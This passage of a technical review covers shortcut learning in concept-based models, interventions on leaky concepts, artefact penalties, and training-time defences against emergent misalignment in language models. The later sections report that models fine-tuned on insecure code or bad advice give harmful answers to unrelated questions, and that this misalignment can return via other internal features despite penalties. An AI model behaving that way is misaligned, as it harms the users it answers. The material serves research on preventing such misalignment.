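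If a network's predictions showed when its concepts were uncertain, users would at least have a warning. But many systems estimate each digit separately, and training then penalises uncertainty. Suppose the network, given (2, 5), assigns equal probability to 2 and 3 for the first digit and to 5 and 4 for the second. The four combinations have sums of 7, 6, 8 and 7, so the right sum gets a probability of only one half and the loss is 0.69. A shortcut that confidently reads the digits as 3 and 4 has a loss of zero. A method called BEARS trains several networks to make different concept predictions, so that their disagreement can show which concepts the training data left undetermined.

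### A soft rule about order

In many fields, experts know which combinations of concepts are plausible even when nobody has labelled them. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, add this knowledge to training as a soft constraint. An ontology here is a set of rules about concepts, such as "a traffic light is not red and green at once". Each combination $c$ receives a penalty $E(c)$ for the rules it breaks, and its weight in training is multiplied by

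$$e^{-\beta E(c)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior. With $\beta = 1$, a combination with a penalty of 2 keeps about 14 per cent of its weight. A hard constraint would remove it entirely, which is disastrous if the rule is mistaken and the combination is the true one.

In their main digit experiment, Song and Hoehndorf always placed the smaller digit first and used a prior that penalised the opposite order. The table compares this prior with training on sums alone, using a method called SPL, and with training on labels for every digit. The F1 score measures how well the network recognised the digits, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns show results from separate networks that were trained on sums up to 8 and tested on sums from 9 to 18.

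| Training signal | Correct sums, all sums in training | Digit F1, all sums in training | Correct sums, 9 to 18 | Digit F1, 9 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 98.5% | 0.21 | 2.9% | 0.04 |
| Sums and ordering prior | 98.8% | 0.50 | 1.4% | 0.08 |
| Full digit labels | 98.9% | 0.99 | 25.9% | 0.28 |

When training covered all sums, the methods were almost equally accurate on sums but differed greatly on digits. The ordering rule more than doubled the digit score, and removing only that rule eliminated most of the gain. BEARS gave better-calibrated confidence than the prior but scored much lower on digits (0.24).

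On larger sums, the prior didn't improve accuracy. The rule about order remained true, but it can't distinguish between readings that both satisfy it. In the smaller example, the swapped readings of (2, 5) and (3, 4) are also in the right order.

The test is also hard for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. No 9 appears in training, because any pair with a 9 sums to at least 9. The first digit in training also never exceeds 4. Only 10 of the 30 possible test pairs have neither a 9 nor a first digit above 4. This helps explain why even full labels led to only 25.9 per cent.

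In the ordinary test, direct supervision of the digits, with a weight of 1 on the concept loss and no ordering rule, raised the digit score to 0.895, compared with 0.498 for the ordering prior alone. With a weight of 0.1, the score was only 0.282. Song and Hoehndorf call this supervision sparse, but the experiment varies the weight of the loss, not the number of labelled digits. It therefore doesn't establish how few labels would be enough, or whether the advantage would hold on larger sums.

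### The right causes and the wrong digit

A designer might hope to prevent such errors by correctly specifying which concepts cause which. An ordinary bottleneck treats every concept as a direct cause of the label. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) instead arrange the concepts in a causal graph, so the model predicts each one only from its causes. A program proposes the graph from data, and a language model with access to background documents then corrects it.

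They tested the design on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether each digit was odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, but all the even digits were green in the test. The program at first connected colour to the answer, and the language model correctly removed the connection.

The causal model still failed the test, as did all the others. Its graph correctly made the answer depend on the number, but the *encoder*, the part of the network that turns the image into internal features, had learned the correlation with colour. When De Felice and colleagues replaced the predicted number with the true one, accuracy rose to about 90 per cent, the largest improvement of any model, but correcting the colour made no difference.

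The experiment separates recognising concepts in the image from reasoning with them, whereas a single accuracy figure combines the two. The reasoning largely carried over to the new colours, but the recognition did not. A prior about how concepts relate to one another can't make up for an encoder that misidentifies them.

The 90 per cent figure is a diagnosis and not a practical repair, since anyone who knows that the digit is a 7 already knows that it is odd. It is also lower than one would expect from a model that has been told the number. One possible reason is that the model computes each concept as

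$$V_i = \sum_j \theta_{ij}(x)\,V_j,$$

where the $V_j$ are its causes and the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ depend on the image $x$. The unfamiliar colours can therefore still affect how the model uses a correct number. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that poor performance by the encoder in new conditions can affect the causal part too.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a leaky model can use what the list leaves out, such as "scales" for recognising reptiles.

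The main example is a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 extra units without labels. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts, and recognised the concepts almost equally well. To make sure that people could still correct it, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss for the label after all the concepts have been set to their true values:

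$$L_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_Y\big(f(c_i, z_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $c_i$ are the true concepts, $z_i$ the values of the extra units, and $f$ the label predictor. With a strong weight on this loss, correcting the concepts improved the predictions. The five most important inputs for each species also overlapped with those in the strict bottleneck by an average of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.0 without this loss.

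This is good evidence that leakage can raise accuracy without making concepts useless, but much weaker evidence about how the model performs in new conditions. The 500 extra units can encode a forest path in the background as easily as a missing concept, and both improve the training score. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier and may severely weaken corrections under a distribution shift, but sets aside the concern about shortcuts because all deep networks have this problem. That is a fair reply to critics who blame only concept models, but it doesn't help a designer who chose a bottleneck to keep the background out.

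### Corrections that do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if two conditions hold: the extra information covers what the concepts miss, and each concept's own information lies in the part of the representation that a correction changes. The paper notes that these conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the label predictor. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a correction can do arbitrarily great harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly does.

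Correcting a concept's value can make the label prediction worse. Suppose the label predictor adds a concept score to the output of one extra unit, and the right total is 1. The network wrongly gives the concept a 0, but the extra unit has learned to compensate by outputting 1. If a person corrects the concept to 1, the total becomes 2.

Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the sequences, the prediction loss was at some point higher than before any correction. This matters because few people would check all 50 concepts. Adding a training loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse reduced the share to 51.4 per cent.

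The harm was usually small. A sequence counts as harmful if any of its corrections raises the average loss even slightly, and the largest rise in a sequence averaged only 0.0054, or 0.0004 with the further loss. Label accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent throughout. The defence therefore mostly holds for familiar photographs, since a leaky model can be accurate and, with suitable training, corrections rarely do much damage.

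Under a distribution shift, the leaked information can become unfamiliar too and remain in the representation after a person corrects the concept. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) calls this leakage poisoning and proposes a design, MixCEM, to limit it. On unfamiliar images, MixCEM's internal representations stayed close to those from training, while those of the concept embedding model and a bottleneck with extra units did not. Corrections were also much more effective with MixCEM. The effect of the corrections is the stronger result, because the evidence about representations comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

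Limiting leakage doesn't solve the other problems. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) compared ten designs and found that none had all six of the properties they checked, which included protection against leakage, attention to the right part of the image and resistance to small changes in the input.

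## Concept signals applied to explanations and internal activations

People often know what a network should ignore even when they can't list everything it should use. A dermatologist might struggle to name every sign of melanoma but knows that surgical ink isn't one of them. Designers can turn this knowledge into a training signal by penalising the network for responding to certain pixels or to a certain direction in its internal activations, or by removing that direction during training. Each method encodes the prior that the right answer doesn't depend on the unwanted feature.

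### Penalties on the wrong pixels

A network's *input gradient* lists how much its output would change if each input number changed slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, treat this list as an explanation of the network's decision and penalise it wherever an annotator has marked the input as irrelevant. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if input number $d$ is irrelevant for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. With $\hat y_{nk}$ as the predicted probability of class $k$, the loss is

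$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The three terms of the loss penalise, in order, wrong answers, large gradients on irrelevant pixels, and large weights. The loss doesn't require large gradients on relevant pixels, because a network that is confident in its answer can have small gradients everywhere.

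To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a small grey patch in a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In training, the patch had a brightness of $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so it revealed the digit. In the test, its brightness was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent in the test, while the same architecture scored 96 per cent on digits without patches. Marking the patches as irrelevant restored test accuracy to 96 per cent.

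Researchers can't use held-out data with the same decoy to choose $\lambda_1$, because a network that relies on the patch scores best on those data. Ross and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_1$ so that the first two loss terms are similar in size, which requires no data from the new conditions.

The penalty doesn't prevent every way of using the patch, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. The ten training shades are 25 units apart, so a network could keep its output constant around each shade and change it only between them. Its gradient on the patch would be zero in every training image, even though it still used the patch to identify the digit. The restored accuracy suggests that the trained network didn't do this.

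### Marked pixels or smaller gradients everywhere

Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that penalising gradients over the whole input can also improve generalisation. Some of the benefit of marking pixels might therefore come from making the network less sensitive to its input in general.

A model with two inputs shows how the two penalties differ. Let $x_1$ be the evidence from the digit and $x_2$ the evidence from the patch, and suppose both always equal the label in training. The score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then fits the data whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Penalizing only $w_2^2$ gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, whereas penalizing $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ gives $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$. If the patch contradicts the digit at test time, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the first model still gives the correct score of 1, while the second gives 0.

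Another experiment by Ross and colleagues shows that the location of the marks matters. They made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the top-row rule instead. They had to mark about 1,000 images for this to work, or 50 if every training batch included some marked ones. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking only the corners made it harder to learn from few examples.

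For photographs, the evidence is indirect. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) applied the same penalty to networks that had learned to rely on known artefacts. Some artefacts covered the whole image, so the mask and the penalty did too. Across six combinations of network and dataset with these whole-image masks, the penalty raised accuracy on images with the artefact by about 4 percentage points on average. Where the mask covered only a timestamp or a shirt collar, the average gain was about 10 points. However, the gains for timestamps were about 6 points, within the range for whole-image masks, so most of the difference came from the collars. The artefacts and datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking a region.

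A later method, CYBORG, uses marks people make on the image regions they judge important, and penalises the network for using the rest. In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024) report that networks trained this way detected synthetic faces, fake irises and abnormal chest X-rays more accurately, and generalised better, than networks trained on the same images without the marks. Shuffling the marks between images would be a stricter comparison, because it would keep the penalty but remove the human knowledge.

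### A direction for the artefact

An annotator can't mark an artefact such as a change in brightness, because it affects every pixel. Dreyer and colleagues instead penalise the network's response to a direction in its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They only need a label for each image saying whether the artefact is present.

Let $a(x)$ be the activations for image $x$, and let $t$ be 1 if the artefact is present and 0 if it isn't. With bars for averages, they estimate the direction as

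$$h = \sum_x \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t - \bar t\big).$$

Suppose the layer has two activations. Two images without the artefact give (0, 0) and (2, 0), and two with it give (1, 2) and (3, 2). The average is (1, 0) without the artefact and (2, 2) with it, and the formula gives the difference, $h = (1, 2)$.

The layers above turn the activations into a score. If that score is $\tilde f(a) = 3a_1 + a_2$, its gradient is (3, 1), and adding the artefact raises the score by $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$. The new loss term is the square of this sensitivity,

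$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f \cdot h\big)^2 = 25.$$

The derivative of this term with respect to the two weights is $2 \times 5 \times (1, 2) = (10, 20)$. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights from (3, 1) to (2, −1). The artefact now changes the score by $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$, so the penalty is zero.

The same step reduced the response to the first activation from 3 to 2. If that activation also indicates disease, the network has lost a third of its response to a useful feature. In the worst case, the disease also moves the activations along (1, 2), and the penalty removes the response to both.

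The way designers estimate the direction also matters. A common alternative trains a linear classifier to detect the artefact and uses the direction perpendicular to its boundary. In the example, the second activation alone separates the two groups, so a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, would return (0, 1). Penalising that direction changes the weights to (3, 0), but the artefact still raises the score by 3. Dreyer and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. Because they had inserted some of the artefacts themselves, they could measure the true change in activations. For one architecture, their estimate had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while directions from classifiers and other regression methods scored below 0.6.

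### Hand X-rays and skin lesions

Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays of children in one age group and hid a nearly invisible message in the pixels of skin-lesion images from one class. The networks learned to use these artefacts. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks with the penalty. They froze the layers up to the one with the estimated direction, because further training there could have changed what the direction represented. The table gives the fine-tuned networks' accuracy in per cent, first on images without the artefact and then on images that all contained it.

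| Images and network | No penalty | Pixel penalty over the whole image | Penalty on the artefact's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Hands, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Hands, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
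| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

The penalty on the direction recovered most of the accuracy lost to brightness and about half to two thirds of that lost to the hidden message. On skin images without the artefact, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 5.5 points, which fits Dreyer and colleagues' explanation that the artefact's direction partly overlaps with useful features.

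Penalising the direction only for the class whose score wrongly depends on it can limit this side effect. In another test, the networks had learned to treat a timestamp as evidence of a tench, a kind of fish. Timestamps share features with digital clocks, so a network that ignored timestamps completely got worse at recognising clocks and related classes. When the penalty applied only to the "tench" score, accuracy on those classes stayed the same.

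Deleting the direction after training was much less reliable. A method that resets the activation along that direction at test time worked well for VGG-16 on the hand images, but it cut EfficientNet's accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2 to 19.7 per cent. The layers above had not been retrained to work with the changed activations, as also happens when someone deletes a concept from a bottleneck without retraining.

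### Removing a direction while a language model trains

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The training examples are consistent with both a model that is harmful in general and one that is harmful only when it writes code.

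*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training. The designers first look for directions linked to the concept. They can use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, or a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. If $v$ is one of these directions, with length 1, the model trains with

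$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

in place of $a$. For $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (2, 1)$, the component along $v$ is 2, and the new activations are (0.8, −0.6), which have no component along $v$. The layers above always receive zero in that direction, so training can't lower the loss by making them respond to it. The designers switch the projection off after training. The model then has the concept again but has had no incentive to use it for the task.

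*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The method requires no examples of good answers to unrelated questions, so it is useful when nobody can collect data from the new conditions.

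*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as baking cakes, leaves a recognisable bias towards that subject in a model's activations. Removing directions during training was less effective here. In tests on three small models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights, removing five directions at the middle layer reduced the bias modestly, but much of it remained.

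### A trait tied to the task

Nadaf (2026), an independent author, tested a similar projection on a model with 14 billion weights in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model read identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 27.7 per cent of unrelated questions. Removing the directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. However, random directions probably carry less of the model's normal activity, and Nadaf didn't run a control matched for that.

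The model also failed to learn the bad advice, and its score on the trained task fell from 0.902 to zero. The task was itself a form of misconduct, and Nadaf measured both outcomes on the same scale of harmfulness, so any change that made all the answers less harmful would lower the task score. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the method destroys useful skills. Harmless tasks would be a better test of that. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) includes such tasks in its tests of other defences, to check whether they prevent learning in general.

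Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object to ablation on the more basic grounds that the problem is the correlation between the concept and the task, and that the original model may need the concept for the task. Their method, GRASP, limits what training can add to the weights and does not alter the activations.

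GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest pattern in each matrix of weight changes, written as $uv^\top$ for two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1. It then discards that model and starts again. At each step of the second run, it removes this pattern from the gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top.$$

If the gradient would change the weights by 5 units along the unwanted pattern and 2 along another, only the change of 2 is applied. Anything the original model stored along the unwanted pattern stays there.

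Nobody has to name the unwanted concept, but the method assumes that it produces the strongest pattern. Ignoring noise from limited data, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the pattern they find and the true one is at least

$$1 - \frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}},$$

where $\|\mu_T\|$ is the strength of the task's average gradient, $\bar\alpha_S$ that of the unwanted concept's, and $r_T$ the number of roughly equal parts that make up the task. If the task has four parts and is a fifth as strong as the concept, the overlap is at least 0.8. If the two are equally strong, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. For a simple task, the strongest pattern could be the task itself.

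In the paper's tests, GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code and kept 98 per cent of the task performance. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold and preserved task performance. It also more than halved the political drift of a model trained on right-leaning financial advice. These results are evidence that an unwanted trait can be separated from the task, even when the task is harmful.

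Nadaf also tried projecting gradients, but it had no effect (26.6 per cent misaligned, compared with 26.7). The choice of directions may explain why this result conflicts with GRASP's. Nadaf took directions from the activations and applied them to the weights, where they overlapped with the misalignment pattern barely more than expected by chance. GRASP finds its pattern in the weight changes. A direction that describes a concept well in the activations can therefore be the wrong one to block in the weights.

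### Steering towards the trait to avoid learning it

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe several such methods as ways of "explaining away" a concept. If something else accounts for the concept in the training examples, the model does not need to learn it. This leads to the recommendation to push the model towards an unwanted trait during training, so that it does not learn the trait itself.

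Suppose the training answers show a trait at level 2 and the model starts at 0. Normal training teaches it to add 2. If the designers add 2 to its activations during training, it has nothing left to learn, and it returns to 0 when they stop. If they subtract 2 instead, it has to learn to add 4, and it ends at 4 when they stop. A projection avoids this problem, because it sets the component to zero however much the model adds.

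Drake and Eberstadt's experiment fits this account. They trained a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misalignment direction, and the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from about 24 to 50 per cent. The result held across three training runs, and steering in random directions didn't raise the share. They attribute the rise to openly harmful advice teaching the trait in many parts of the network at once, so that opposing one direction makes the rest compensate. They expect removing the direction to work better with insecure code, where the harm is hidden.

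Bhalla and colleagues work mainly with preference data, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that distinguish the two groups, and people decide which of these the model should learn. One way to exclude a concept is to subtract its score $s_u$ from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y).$$

For example, a cheerful answer might have a reward of 3 and a cheerfulness score of 2, while a plainer but better answer has a reward of 2 and a score of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected rewards are 1 and 2, so training now favours the plainer answer.

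To test this, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5 per cent of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Correcting the reward, steering towards the trait, and asking for the trait in the training prompt each substantially reduced the trait. Deleting the words that expressed it worked less reliably for diffuse traits. The researchers knew which traits to look for, which made the test easier than a real audit. But they also examined Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

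*Features as Rewards* (2026) also uses internal features as a positive signal, training a model to make claims that simple classifiers of those features rate as factually correct. As with the video rewards, the model could learn to get high ratings from the classifiers without becoming more accurate.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

Blocking a direction helps only if the unwanted behaviour depends on it. In models that were already misaligned, one or a few directions usually accounted for only part of the behaviour. Removing the directions while the model answered questions eliminated 36 per cent of the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment, and a similar test by Drake and Eberstadt reduced the misalignment rate from 21 to 10 per cent. Blocking directions during training can have a larger effect, and in Nadaf's experiment it reduced misalignment to zero, but further training can also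 lead the network to produce the same behaviour without those directions.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that had become misaligned through training on bad financial advice. From the tens of thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder, they chose 20 that changed between the two models and passed a causal test. To pass, adding a feature to the original model had to cause misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned model against it had to reduce them.

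They then trained the original model again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation in each model. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 costs 0.09, and a fall to 0.3 costs nothing. The model can therefore keep using a feature as much as it did before, which addresses part of the objection that blocking a concept destroys useful knowledge.

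The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six kinds of harmful training data. Performance on the trained task fell by about 4 per cent in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features worked for all six kinds, although they were selected using only the financial advice data. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, had little or only partial effect, so the reduction in misalignment didn't come from restricting the model in general.

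These results are for a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the later layers, which the penalty doesn't reach, so its return didn't require changes in those layers. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment, so the information behind it was still passing through that layer.

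The researchers searched again and found other features in the same layer that could control the behaviour. When they penalised both the old and new features from the start, misalignment stayed consistently lower during long training. Designers can therefore penalise more features as they find them, but they have to let a model become misaligned first to find them.
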